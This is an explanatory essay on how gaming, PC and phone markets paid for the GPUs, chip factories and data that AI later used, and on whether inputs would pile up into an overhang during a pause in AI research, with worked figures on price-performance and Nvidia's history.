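# How Other Industries Build the Hardware, Data and Power That AI Later Uses

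## What AI needs to grow, and how an unused stock of inputs can form

Other industries built much of what artificial intelligence (AI) now runs on. AI chips descend from graphics cards for video games, and the factories that make them expanded by filling orders for personal computers and phones. The text and pictures used to train AI came from people using the web. More recently, cryptocurrency miners have begun renting out sites and grid connections that they acquired for mining. Hardly any of these people had AI in mind, and for much of the 1990s and 2000s few AI researchers could benefit, because neural networks, the approach that now dominates the field, were out of favour. If AI research slowed down again, for lack of money or ideas or because governments ordered it, would chips, data and power keep accumulating, so that progress leapt ahead when the slowdown ended?

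A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. During training, a computer runs many examples through the network, measures how wrong each output is, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text, and the task is to predict what comes next. Running the finished model to serve users is called inference, which also takes computing power.

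### Chips, data and power

Here, an input is anything that AI development uses up or runs on. Chips come first because training takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Every piece of text has to pass through the network's parameters, so doubling both the text and the number of parameters roughly quadruples the work. People in the field call this work "compute", and use the same word loosely for the hardware that does it. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from a research group that tracks the industry, ranks AI chips as the most important physical input to AI and reports that one company in Taiwan makes almost all of them.

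A model can only learn patterns that occur in its training data, and a large network trained on too few examples tends to memorise them. Unlike hardware, data does not wear out with use, and copying it costs almost nothing, so a text posted in 2003 is as good for training today as it was then.

AI also needs electricity and sites that can deliver it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the power drawn by the AI chips Epoch tracks at more than 10 gigawatts, excluding server and building overheads. One gigawatt is roughly what a million American homes use, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and a data centre of that size takes about two years to build. Nobody can store electricity on this scale for years, but the capacity to deliver it lasts. The most important part of that capacity is the grid connection, the approved and built link that lets a site draw a stated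 amount of power.

A common yardstick for a model's quality is pretraining loss, which Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes as a measure of how well a raw language model can compress text. A model that predicts the next word well needs less information to reconstruct a passage, and its loss is lower. Loss falls fairly predictably as the network, the data and the computation grow together. Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, notes that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Epoch AI reports that more compute, power and data have consistently led to better performance. The compute behind leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or some 10,000-fold in all.

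Methods also improved over the same years, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement the hardware caused. Between 2019 and 2025, the length of software tasks that AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate doubled every seven months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) argues that growth in compute drove this trend, partly because researchers need compute to run the experiments that produce better methods. Using OpenAI's forecasts of its own compute spending, which show slower growth than before, the paper projects that AI able to do month-long tasks will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. The scenario is mainly illustrative, and it excludes the case in which AI speeds up AI research so much that software improves without more hardware, so the four-year gap is more informative than either date.

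### What stalled, and what did not

The basic recipe for training neural networks became popular in the second half of the 1980s, but progress stalled in the 1990s. Networks with many layers were hard to train, computers could handle only small ones, and there was little training data. On problems of that size, rival methods such as support vector machines (which sort examples into classes by finding the widest gap between them) often did as well, were easier to use and had firmer theory behind them. Many researchers and funders moved to other approaches, though a few groups persisted and banks used neural networks to read cheques. Meanwhile, chips kept getting faster and cheaper, for customers who had mostly never heard of neural networks, and people kept putting words and photographs online. In 2012, a neural network won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Its makers had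 trained it on two gaming graphics cards, using photographs from the web.

Call any period in which AI research advances slowly a stall, whether the cause is money, ideas or rules.

### Overhang

An overhang is a stock of inputs larger than AI currently uses, which would allow AI to improve quickly once work resumes after a pause. Writers on AI policy also define the word in other ways. *Cruxes for overhang*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, defines it by how much more capable leading labs could quickly make their systems if they wanted to and were allowed to. That could be measured in factors of ten of training compute. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* applies the word to the gap between what AI can do during a pause and what it could do without one. Defining overhang by inputs is narrower, but chips and megawatts can be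 counted, and they are what other markets supply.

An unused stock of inputs can mean two things that are easy to confuse. In one case, the stock physically exists, such as chips in data centres and text on disks. In the other, chips have become cheaper for the computing they provide, so the same budget buys more, even though nothing was sitting unused.

A large stock of inputs already exists, even though AI development has not stalled. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 chip makers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU used as a common unit. Perhaps 12 to 16 million of those were operating. The five AI developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's operating total. Other companies were using the rest for work such as running smaller or openly available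 models, recommending videos and generating images, so a leading lab that wanted those chips would have to outbid them.

A stock of compute that could be used for research can also build up inside the labs. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes slowing AI down by having companies move compute away from the research that makes models more capable. In the paper's example, a company cuts that research from 64% of its compute to 19%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. The company keeps its chips, so if it later dropped the limit on research, it could return them to that work without buying anything.

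A better price for chips takes longer to use than chips that already exist, because someone still has to order, make and install the new ones. But the benefit of a better price doesn't become outdated. After a five-year stall, a chip bought at the start is five years old, while a buyer who waited gets the newest design.

### How much a better price is worth

The relation is simple:

affordable compute = budget × price-performance

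Price-performance is the number of computing operations per second that one dollar of hardware buys. Multiplying it by a lab's budget gives the total speed of the hardware the lab can buy, and running that hardware for longer gives more operations in total. Epoch AI estimates that, after adjusting for inflation, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second in early 2023 and about 1.4 × 10^12 by the end of 2025, an increase to about two and a half times the earlier figure. An operation on 8-bit numbers counts as eight bit-operations.

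Now suppose that a stall begins, that price-performance goes on improving by 30% a year, and that a lab returns afterwards with exactly the budget it had before. After three years it can afford 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3, or about 2.2 times as much compute. After five years it can afford about 3.7 times as much. The figure of 30% is roughly the historical rate for AI chips, as Epoch AI gives it. The group's latest estimate, for 2023 to 2025, is higher, at 49% a year with a 90% range of 36% to 66%, and compounding makes the difference matter:

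| Yearly gain in price-performance | Compute for the same budget after 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (historical rate) | 2.2 times | 3.7 times |
| 36% (low end of latest estimate) | 2.5 times | 4.7 times |
| 49% (latest estimate) | 3.3 times | 7.3 times |
| 66% (high end of latest estimate) | 4.6 times | 12.6 times |

I would be wrong to treat the higher rate as a forecast for a stall.

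The estimate comes from three years in which AI companies were buying chips as fast as suppliers could make them. Progress over that period was very uneven. Epoch AI found gains of only 6% a year until mid-2024, then a rough doubling as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The estimate also uses the peak speeds on specification sheets, which real workloads seldom reach. For a period of weak AI demand, 30% is a safer working figure, though it is also only an assumption.

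According to Epoch AI, the cost of training is rising 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49-fold yearly gain in price-performance gives about 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth in training compute, so most of the recent growth came from bigger budgets. At fivefold a year, a 2.2-fold gain equals about six months of growth and a 3.7-fold gain about ten. A lab that stopped for five years and returned with its old budget would get less than a year's worth of the recent growth from cheaper chips. For a bigger jump, it would need more money or access to chips that already existed.

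### How a pause is supposed to lead to a jump

The usual argument concerns a pause imposed by governments. AI Impacts illustrates it with a thought experiment in which a worldwide ban stops all progress in AI capabilities for five years and then ends completely. Hardware keeps improving during the ban. As soon as the ban ends, labs can train systems with far more compute than anyone could have used before it, and capabilities rise quickly until they return to their old trend. Researchers and the public would then have little time to adjust to each new level of capability.

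The economic model in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assumes that installed compute doubles every six months, whatever a paused lab does. A companion paper, Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), applies this to a lab that starts a year late. Installed compute has quadrupled by then, so the lab can follow its original research path with one eighth of its compute instead of half. If it still used half, its research would go only about twice as fast, because the model's numerical scenario assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles research speed.

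People disagree about whether labs would catch up in this way. AI Impacts contrasts two simple scenarios, one in which a lab returns to where it would have been without the pause, and one in which it resumes progress at the old rate and stays behind by the length of the pause. The actual outcome would presumably be somewhere between the two.

Both of Gan's papers take the growth of compute as given, but someone has to pay for it. In the papers' models, labs can keep serving customers while research is paused, so AI's own revenue might pay for the growth. If a stall began because customers or investors had lost interest, the money would have to come from elsewhere.

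### Four questions for each case

In several cases in the history of chips, data and power, the money came from outside AI, at least for a time. Four questions help to compare these cases.

1. Did outside demand pay? Outside demand means purchases by buyers whose purpose is not AI, such as gamers or phone makers. Where they paid, the input could grow whatever happened to AI.
2. Did the building happen while AI was stalled? If an input grows while AI is booming, AI companies may use it as fast as it appears, and nothing accumulates.
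3. Could AI use the result without costly conversion? Bitcoin miners own huge numbers of ASICs, chips built for one task, and these cannot run AI models. The miners' grid connections are another matter.
4. How large was the AI share, meaning the part of the input's total sales that went to AI? AI Impacts points out that AI is a major market for GPUs and the only market for TPUs, Google's own AI chips, so a pause in AI would probably slow the improvement of both.

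Demand from outside AI and AI's share of the market have to be assessed separately, because both can rise at once. Gamers could spend more on chips every year and still account for a shrinking part of the market if AI companies' spending grew faster. If AI then stalled, it would matter whether gamers' spending alone could pay for the next generation of chips.

AI Impacts describes an example from outside computing that shows how these questions work. The land speed record stopped rising in 1939, when war drew industry to other things, and made no significant progress until 1963. Engines kept improving during the stall because air forces and later airlines paid for better jets, and record-breaking cars made up practically none of that market. The better engines existed for a good part of the stall, but private buyers could not readily get them until after 1958. A jet-powered car finally took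 the record in 1963, and the record then climbed very quickly for two years.

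## How video games paid for the graphics processor

People who played computer games paid for the chips that later trained neural networks, just as air forces and airlines had paid for better jet engines. The largest chips from Nvidia, the main supplier discussed here, had 3 million transistors (the tiny switches that chips compute with) in 1997 and 3 billion in 2009. But game players paid only for what games needed, and others did the work that made the chips usable for research. Until about 2007, researchers could use them only with great difficulty.

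### Why pictures and neural networks need the same arithmetic

A 3D game stores each object as a mesh of triangles. To show the object, the computer works out where each corner of each triangle (a vertex) falls on the screen, then which pixels the triangle covers, then what colour each pixel should be. To place a vertex, it multiplies the vertex's coordinates by a matrix, a table of numbers with four rows and four columns, and then divides so that distant things look smaller. The matrix step alone takes 16 multiplications and 12 additions. Working out colour is also mostly multiplying and adding. For example, the computer multiplies the redness of a surface by the strength of each lamp and adds up the results.

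A screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, redrawn 60 times a second, needs about 124 million pixel colours every second. At 100 operations each, that is over 12 billion operations a second. Each pixel's colour can be calculated independently of its neighbours, so a chip can run the same short program on hundreds of pixels at once.

A unit in a neural network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight (one of the network's parameters), adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a simple curve:

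output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

If each row of a matrix W holds the weights of one unit in a layer, and each column of a matrix X holds one example from a batch, then the matrix product W × X, plus the constants, gives the sums for the whole layer for every example. Each entry is a separate sum of products, which a chip can compute without waiting for the others. Training adds more matrix products of the same kind.

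A central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip that runs most of a computer's programs, is poorly suited to this work. Much of its area goes to control circuits and caches, which are small stores of recently used data. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) explain in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* that graphics chips can do many calculations at once because they devote many more transistors to processing data. Graphics chips also have much faster connections to memory, which games use to load surface patterns and neural networks use to load weights.

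Graphics chips were not a perfect match for neural networks, because they computed each pixel independently, while a matrix product adds many numbers into one sum. Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2005), in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, had to split each sum into several passes because the programs for adjacent pixels could not communicate. They also considered other methods, including support vector machines, but ruled them out for graphics chips because those methods read memory too often. Gaming hardware happened to suit neural networks better, though they were out of favour at the time.

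### From fixed circuits to programs

Game consoles such as the Sony PlayStation created a mass market for 3D games in the 1990s, and PC owners wanted the same. More than 60 new companies entered the market, according to *Evolution of the Graphics Processing Unit (GPU)* (Dally, Keckler and Kirk, 2021). Dally and Keckler work for Nvidia and Kirk was its chief scientist, so this is an insider account. Nvidia's first successful 3D chip, the RIVA 128 of 1997, used fixed circuits to fill in the pixels of each triangle, while the CPU processed the vertices. In Acquired's interview *Jensen Huang*, Nvidia's chief executive recalls designing an early chip to be as large and fast as possible, and pricing it higher than he expected any competitor to dare. Nobody could use such a chip for general computing, but some players were willing to pay for bigger, faster ones.

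Game studios then wanted scenes too detailed for a CPU to calculate the position of every vertex in time for each frame. Nvidia's GeForce 256 (1999) moved these calculations, which needed floating-point arithmetic, onto the graphics chip. A floating-point number consists of some digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation, so it can represent very large and very small values. Cheap graphics cards now had the kind of arithmetic that scientists use, but their circuits could still perform only a fixed set of operations.

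Game studios next wanted effects that the chip's designers had not foreseen. A studio that wants its own look for water or skin needs to write its own rule for colouring pixels. Chip makers responded with programmable shaders, short programs that run once for every vertex or every pixel. Nvidia introduced them for vertices in 2001. In 2002 ATI's Radeon 9700 and Nvidia's GeForce FX brought them to pixels, using 24-bit and 32-bit floating-point numbers respectively. *The GPU Computing Era* (Nickolls and Dally, 2010) explains that graphics needed the extra precision because scenes with both very bright and very dark areas required a wider range of values, and because the edges of moving shapes would sparkle without accurate rounding.

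Microsoft's Direct3D, the interface through which Windows games use graphics cards, had to support these features before studios could rely on them. Version 9 arrived in December 2002 and added floating-point textures, according to ACM SIGGRAPH's *The Eras of GPU Development* (2025), a history from the professional society for computer graphics. A texture is an image that the chip lays over a surface, but one that can hold floating-point numbers can also hold a matrix.

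By about 2004, graphics chips could do arithmetic much faster than CPUs. Dally and colleagues put the peak speed of Nvidia's GeForce 6 at 108 billion operations a second, against 8 billion for a CPU of the time. To use that speed, scientists had to set up their calculations as graphics tasks. They put the data into textures, drew triangles over them, and read the answer from the resulting colours.

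### The chip of 2006

Until the mid-2000s, graphics chips had separate processors for vertices and pixels, typically in a ratio of about one to three. Lindholm, Nickolls and colleagues (2008), in *NVIDIA Tesla*, explain why Nvidia abandoned this design. A scene of large triangles kept the pixel processors busy while most of the vertex processors sat idle, and a scene of small triangles did the reverse. The two types had also become so similar that designing both was wasteful, and the next version of Direct3D added another type of shader, which made it even harder to choose a fixed ratio. Microsoft's Xbox 360 console had used an early chip with shared processors for vertices and pixels in 2005. Nvidia's GeForce 8800, released in November 2006, had 128 identical processors that could do any of these jobs.

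Games alone justified that change, and a processor that can run every kind of shader is close to being a general-purpose computer. But the designers also added features mainly for general-purpose computing. Programs could now read and write memory at any address, as ordinary software does. Groups of processors could share intermediate results and wait for one another, so a matrix product no longer needed a separate pass for each stage of a sum.

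Nvidia also wrote CUDA, a programming system based on the common language C. A programmer writes the instructions for one element of a calculation, and the chip runs them for thousands of elements in parallel. Nvidia launched CUDA alongside the chip in 2006 and released the first version in 2007. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) explains that before CUDA, programmers could use a graphics chip only by translating their problem into graphical operations.

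### Who paid

The GeForce 8800's chip took four years and $475 million to develop, according to *History of the Modern Graphics Processor, Part 4* (De Maesschalck, 2013). No neural-network laboratory of the time could have paid anything close to that. A chip that is very expensive to design can still be cheap if enough are sold. By early 2010 Nvidia had sold more than 180 million chips that could run CUDA, and $475 million spread over that many is less than $3 each, although later designs in that total had development costs of their own.

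Nvidia's annual revenue grew from under $400 million in the year to January 2000 to $4.1 billion in the year to January 2008. In slides for a chip conference, Nvidia (2007) described its chips' performance as "pulled by the insatiable demands of PC game market".

The share that came from games is harder to determine because Nvidia did not report it separately. Nvidia's *Fiscal Year 2010 Form 10-K* (2010), its annual report to the US securities regulator, divides sales into four segments. The GeForce segment brought in somewhat more than half of revenue in these years, but some GeForce buyers wanted to edit photographs or simply bought a PC that had one of the chips inside. Other segments included chips for phones, motherboards and professional designers. The professional segment also included products for scientific computing, and neural networks do not appear as a market because their share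 was too small to report.

During the financial crisis, Nvidia (2009) reported revenue of $481 million for the quarter to January 2009, 60% less than a year before. Sales of GeForce chips and related products had almost halved in three months, according to the business writer Sramana Mitra.

| Year to January | Revenue | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | $4.1 billion | $798 million profit |
| 2009 | $3.4 billion | $30 million loss |
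| 2010 | $3.3 billion | $68 million loss |
| 2011 | $3.5 billion | $253 million profit |

Revenue reached $4.0 billion the following year and about $4.3 billion in the year to January 2013. Outside demand does not guarantee steady growth, and for two years it failed to keep Nvidia, the main designer of these chips, in profit. But Nvidia had $1.26 billion in cash and securities at the start of 2009, and it introduced its next design, Fermi, during the second loss-making year.

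### What CUDA cost Nvidia

Every GeForce buyer paid for CUDA's circuits, though very few had any use for them. Huang wanted them on gaming cards anyway, because programmers write for machines that many people own. Glenn K. Lockwood's *From Jensen Huang*, a set of notes on a 2026 podcast interview, quotes him as saying that CUDA "completely consumed all of the company's gross profit dollars". In Wccftech's *NVIDIA CEO Reveals How the Company Survived an Existential Threat*, he says that CUDA raised costs by 50% when the gross margin was 35%, and that Nvidia's market value fell to about $1.5 billion.

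Gross margin is the share of sales revenue left after the cost of making the products. At a 35% margin, products that sell for $100 cost $65 to make. If that cost rises by half, to $97.50, only $2.50 is left for research, salaries and everything else. So Huang's two figures are at least consistent with each other.

Nvidia's accounts show that the company as a whole did not lose all its gross profit to CUDA. It sold GeForce 8 cards with CUDA throughout the year to January 2008 and made a profit of $798 million that year. Even in the bad quarter to April 2009, when it had an operating loss of $231 million, the figures in its *Q1'11 Form 10-Q* (2010) imply a gross margin of 29%. Huang may be remembering the effect on particular cards. The market value of $1.5 billion also looks doubtful. In July 2009 the shares held by people other than directors and executives were worth about $6.7 billion,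 so the lower figure could only describe a much lower point or a different period.

Adding circuits for CUDA still made the chips more expensive for every customer. The next big chip, the GT200 of 2008, had an area of 583 square millimetres, about six times that of a dual-core CPU, and a standard silicon wafer yielded only 94 of them, according to Perspectives' *Heterogeneous Computing using GPGPUs*. It is unclear how much of that area served CUDA, since the same processors draw the pictures, and the crisis makes it hard to tell what investors thought of the plan. But margins recovered while CUDA stayed on the chips. Nvidia's *2011 Annual Report* gives a record 48.1% for the last quarter of that financial year, and the margin for the whole of the next year was 51.4%.

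### Neural networks on gaming cards

Researchers were running neural networks on graphics cards before CUDA existed. At Soongsil University in Seoul, Oh and Jung used a Radeon 9700 Pro to find text in images (*GPU implementation of neural networks*, 2004). They stored the network's weights in one texture and a large batch of image patches in another, then had the card draw a rectangle over the whole screen. For each pixel, the card multiplied a row of weights by a column of inputs, so the finished "picture" was the matrix product. The card was about 20 times as fast as a CPU. Creating the textures took nearly nine-tenths of its time, and the arithmetic was almost instant. The network was small, though, and the card was used only to run it, not to train it.

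Steinkraus and colleagues trained a simple two-layer network to recognise handwritten digits. They chose gaming hardware because one of them had found that special machines for machine learning were expensive, unreliable and obsolete within a few years. A top graphics card cost $200 to $500, and a faster one that could run the same code would soon follow. An ATI card with 24-bit numbers was fastest, but training makes many tiny adjustments to the weights, and 24-bit precision lost too many of them. The error rate was about twice as high as on a CPU. Nvidia's GeForce 6800 Ultra used 32-bit numbers and matched the CPU's accuracy at up to 3.3 times the speed.

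Much of that speedup did not require a graphics card. Intel's own library of tuned matrix routines made the CPU 2.2 times as fast, so the graphics card was only about 50% faster than good CPU software. *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* (Chellapilla, Puri and Simard, 2006) reported a similar gap for convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns at every position in an image. Its method copied the overlapping patches of the image into one large table, which turned the search into an ordinary matrix product. A tuned library then ran it 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast on the CPU, and a graphics card 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast, so few researchers would learn to write shaders for such a small gain over the CPU.

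Three years later the gain was much bigger. Raina and colleagues, at Stanford, used CUDA and a GeForce GTX 280 to train deep belief networks, which learn one layer at a time from examples without labels. Published networks of that kind had between 1.6 and 3.8 million parameters, and the Stanford group wanted 100 million. They kept all the parameters in the card's own memory, because moving data to and from the card could take far longer than the calculation. The card was 12 to 72 times as fast as a dual-core CPU running a tuned library, and the speedup was greatest for the largest networks. It trained a network with 45 million parameters on a million examples in 29 minutes, which took the CPU over a day. Training a four-layer network of about 100 million parameters took around a day instead of several weeks. In the same year, *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel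 Graphics Multiprocessors* (Scherer and Behnke, 2009) reported that CUDA sped up the training of convolutional networks about a hundredfold.

Cireşan and colleagues, in Switzerland, asked whether the sophisticated methods of the previous decade had been necessary. They trained a plain network of many layers with the simple method of the 1980s, but with far more computation, on a GTX 280 graphics card. To avoid running out of examples, they stretched and rotated the 60,000 training images of handwritten digits afresh before every pass. Their best network had 12 million weights and misread 0.35% of the test digits, compared with 0.39% and 0.40% in the best previously published results.

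Training took 114.5 hours. The card ran the main calculations 40 times as fast as the CPU, so without it the same experiment would have taken about six months. The speedup was probably inflated by a slow CPU program. According to the paper, the CPU's special instructions for handling several numbers at once could have made that program up to four times as fast. If the comparison left them out, the fair figure is nearer 10. Even a tenfold speedup cuts the experiment from about seven weeks to five days, which lets a researcher try many more ideas in a year.

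### Two cards in 2012

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, moved from digits to photographs. Their network, the contest winner of 2012 now known as AlexNet, had 60 million parameters and learned to sort 1.2 million labelled photographs into 1,000 categories. It was too big for the 3 gigabytes of memory on one GeForce GTX 580, so they split it across two. Training took five to six days. (Dally and colleagues write two weeks, but the shorter figure is from the original paper.)

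The contest counted an answer as wrong if the correct category was not among a program's five best guesses. AlexNet on its own was wrong about 18% of the time. The team's winning entry, which averaged several such networks, was wrong 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which used other methods.

These cards were ordinary gaming products. Here is the GTX 580 next to a good desktop CPU that came out two months later:

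| | GeForce GTX 580 | Intel Core i7-2600K |
|---|---|---|
| Launch price | $499 | $317 |
| Processor cores | 512 | 4 |
| Clock speed | 1.54 GHz | 3.4 GHz |
| Operations per core per tick | 2 | 16 |
| Peak operations per second | 1,580 billion | 218 billion |
| Peak per dollar | 3.2 billion | 0.7 billion |

Peak speed for 32-bit numbers is the number of cores times the clock speed times the operations each core performs per clock cycle. The card's peak speed was about seven times the CPU's. At $499, it offered more than four times as much speed per dollar, although the 3-gigabyte version that Krizhevsky and colleagues used cost somewhat more. If one CPU had reached the same fraction of its peak speed as the two cards did, it would have needed about 80 days to train AlexNet.

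A rich company such as Google could get around this by using many machines, which a university group generally could not afford. In the same year, Ranzato, Monga and colleagues used 1,000 machines with 16,000 CPU cores for three days to train a network with a billion connections on unlabelled images (*Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, 2012). The task was different, so the two projects are not directly comparable. Researchers later repeated the Google experiment on 48 GPUs, according to Dally and colleagues.

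The 2012 result depended on more than better hardware. Krizhevsky and colleagues also used a type of unit that trains faster and a new way to stop the network from memorising its examples, and they needed the labelled photographs. Still, they wrote that they expected better results simply from waiting for faster GPUs and larger datasets.

### Whether games alone would have been enough

Other customers paid for 3D graphics before game players did. From 1968, Evans and Sutherland built specialized graphics machines for demanding uses such as flight simulators, and in the late 1980s Silicon Graphics sold expensive workstations to professionals. Nvidia's founders set out to fit that kind of machine onto a chip that a PC owner could afford.

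CUDA drew on university research, some of it paid for by US government agencies. A group at Stanford under Bill Dally had designed experimental computers called Imagine and Merrimac, which push long streams of data through many processors at once. The group created the programming language Brook for Merrimac, and a later version ran on graphics chips. Dally began advising Nvidia in 2003 on the design that became the GeForce 8. Ian Buck, Brook's main developer and a co-author of the 2005 neural-network experiment, joined Nvidia in 2004 and later developed CUDA with others there. ATI's later owner, AMD, adopted Brook for its own chips.

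Nvidia then spent money to get people to use CUDA. Its chief scientist helped create a course at the University of Illinois, and the company funded centres at many other universities. By 2010 more than 300 universities were teaching CUDA. Game players had not asked for this, and Nvidia did it years before scientific customers could have repaid the cost.

Supercomputing customers played a smaller part than one might expect. At their request, Fermi, the design behind the GTX 580, gained fast 64-bit arithmetic and error-correcting memory. Neural networks needed neither feature, and Cireşan and colleagues set their record with 32-bit numbers on a gaming card. Consumer sales mostly subsidized supercomputing, rather than the reverse. In *NVIDIA Fermi*, a white paper that Nvidia published, Glaskowsky credits games and other consumer uses with the sales volumes that made chips for supercomputing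 affordable. Titan, an American supercomputer with 18,688 Nvidia GPUs, took first place in the world ranking in November 2012, after AlexNet had won.

If Nvidia had never invested in scientific computing, unified processors would still have arrived, because games needed them, and their arithmetic would have kept improving. Brook already existed, and someone else would probably have produced a usable programming system, though perhaps some years later. Without games, it is hard to see who would have paid $475 million to develop such a chip in 2006. Government laboratories might have funded a few parallel machines, but a student could not have bought one for $500. Games were nearly indispensable to the chip's development, but public research and Nvidia's willingness to spend ahead of demand mattered more in making it usable for science.

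The delay limited how much hardware could build up for AI. Gamers had been funding 3D chips since the 1990s, but a researcher using one in 2005 gained little over good CPU software, and chips that were easy to program had existed for only about six years when AlexNet won. The 180 million CUDA chips sold by early 2010 were also hard to combine for training a single network, because they sat in separate PCs. Even within one cluster, as Cireşan and colleagues noted, communication delays between computers made it hard to spread the training. AlexNet's makers needed only two recent cards, at a price that millions of other buyers had made possible.

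## How phones and personal computers paid for chip factories and memory

Nvidia designed the chips in AlexNet's two graphics cards but had no factory to make them, so it sent its designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, or company that makes chips for other companies to sell. Nvidia could hardly have built its own factory. A typical modern one costs about $10 billion and takes three to five years to build, according to Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works*, and Nvidia's yearly revenue at the time was less than half that sum. Designing a chip is far cheaper. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* mentions startups that spent $50 million to $75 million, including software, to create chips for an advanced TSMC process. A designer can spend millions instead of billions only because many other customers share the foundry's factory.

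### Why a new factory needs so many customers

A chip factory cost about $4 million around 1970 ($31 million in 2024 dollars) and costs $10 billion to $20 billion or more today, according to an article on SemiWiki, a website about the chip industry. In the early 1990s the cost was $1 billion, according to The Fab, an unsigned online history and so a weaker source. Rock's law, an industry rule of thumb named after the investor Arthur Rock, holds that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years.

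Companies kept paying because each new manufacturing generation, or node, made transistors cheaper. Flamm (2018), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, sets out the relation:

cost per transistor = processing cost per area of silicon × area per transistor

A new node traditionally shrank the smallest features by 30%. Since 0.7 × 0.7 is about 0.5, a transistor took up about half the area. If processing a given area of silicon cost the same as before, each transistor also cost about half as much. The cost per transistor therefore fell by 21% a year when a new node came every three years, and by almost 30% a year when one came every two.

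In practice, processing became more expensive at each node. Manufacturers offset this for decades by moving to larger wafers, the silicon discs on which they make chips, but the last such move was around 2002. Transistors also shrank less than the rule implied. Flamm calculates from Intel's figures that the average area per transistor fell by 38% per node between the 130-nanometre and 22-nanometre generations. If processing costs rise by 30% at such a node, a transistor becomes only about 19% cheaper.

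That saving also depends on keeping the factory busy. TSMC planned to spend $40 billion in Arizona on capacity for 50,000 wafers a month, according to SemiAnalysis' *TSMC 3nm Fab Costs*. The site could process 3 million wafers over five years, so the investment alone comes to about $13,000 per wafer, before wages, materials and electricity. If orders filled only half the capacity, the investment would come to about $27,000 per wafer, and the newer process might no longer be worth using.

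Phone processors can fill a factory much more easily than large AI chips can. A standard wafer has room for about 640 phone processors of 100 square millimetres each, or about 60 GPUs of the largest size. Without defects, the Arizona site would take three months to make processors for 100 million phones and about ten days to make a million of the GPUs.

TSMC has to keep reinvesting, and typically spends 30% to 50% of its revenue on buildings and equipment, according to Conversable Economist's *Semiconductors, Moore's Law and Rock's Law* (2025). Phone sales in one year therefore help pay for the manufacturing process that other customers will use a few years later.

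### Who bought each generation first

From the 1970s to the mid-1990s, DRAM chips, the working memory of computers, were usually the first products made on a new manufacturing node. DRAM was the industry's highest-volume standard product, and sales to the growing computer market paid for the newest equipment. Intel had started out in DRAM but left the business in 1985, and its manufacturing then fell behind. Flamm finds that in 1989 Intel's processors reached a new node two years later than DRAM, and in 1991 three years later.

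Intel caught up in 1997 by adopting a new node every two years, and it kept roughly to that schedule until 2014. The buyers were mostly the same as before, since a PC contains both a processor and memory. The industry also used a shared roadmap, which grew out of an American research consortium, to coordinate suppliers so that new machines and materials would be ready at the same time.

Graphics chips usually came later. The GeForce 8800 of 2006 used a 90-nanometre process when Intel was already selling 65-nanometre processors.

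Phones then took over from PCs in funding the most advanced chip factories. By early 2017 TSMC was making 10-nanometre chips in volume for Apple, while Intel expected its own 10-nanometre processors no earlier than late 2018. These names exaggerate TSMC's lead, because node names no longer correspond to any single measurement. Flamm notes that many in the industry considered TSMC's version only about half a generation ahead of Intel's previous process. Still, a foundry working for a phone maker had reached the leading edge, and any chip designer could hire a foundry, whereas Intel had kept its best factories mostly for its own processors.

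### Seven nanometres, from phones to the A100

Phones such as Apple's iPhone XS began using chips made with TSMC's 7-nanometre process in 2018, two years before Nvidia used it for the A100, a data-centre GPU that became a standard chip for training AI. In 2020, phone chips still brought in nearly half of TSMC's revenue. Nvidia's data-centre sales in the year before the A100 were about $3 billion, less than a third of the price of a typical chip factory, and not all of those sales were for AI.

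One reason for the delay is that large chips are more likely to contain defects, which are common when a process is new. In a simple model with defects scattered at random, the share of chips with no defects is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area in square centimetres. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 82% of phone chips of one square centimetre have no defects, compared with 19% of chips the size of the A100. Once engineers halve the defect rate, the figures are 90% and 44%. Phone makers can therefore use a process before it is ready for the largest GPUs, and their orders pay for the period when engineers improve it.

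Designers can reduce the problem by adding spare parts to a chip. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, give the example of the H100, the A100's successor. Its full design has 18,432 processor cores for 32-bit arithmetic, but the products sold use at most 16,896, so Nvidia can switch off faulty ones. AMD avoided most of the problem by making a smaller chip, and was selling a 7-nanometre data-centre GPU by the end of 2018. The A100's two-year wait was therefore partly Nvidia's choice.

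Nvidia's previous flagship, the V100 of 2017, had 21 billion transistors. The new process let Nvidia fit 54 billion, 2.6 times as many, into almost the same area on the A100. The A100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic was 2.5 times the V100's. The two ratios are close partly by coincidence, because Nvidia had also redesigned the circuits, but it could not have fitted the new circuits on a chip made with the old process.

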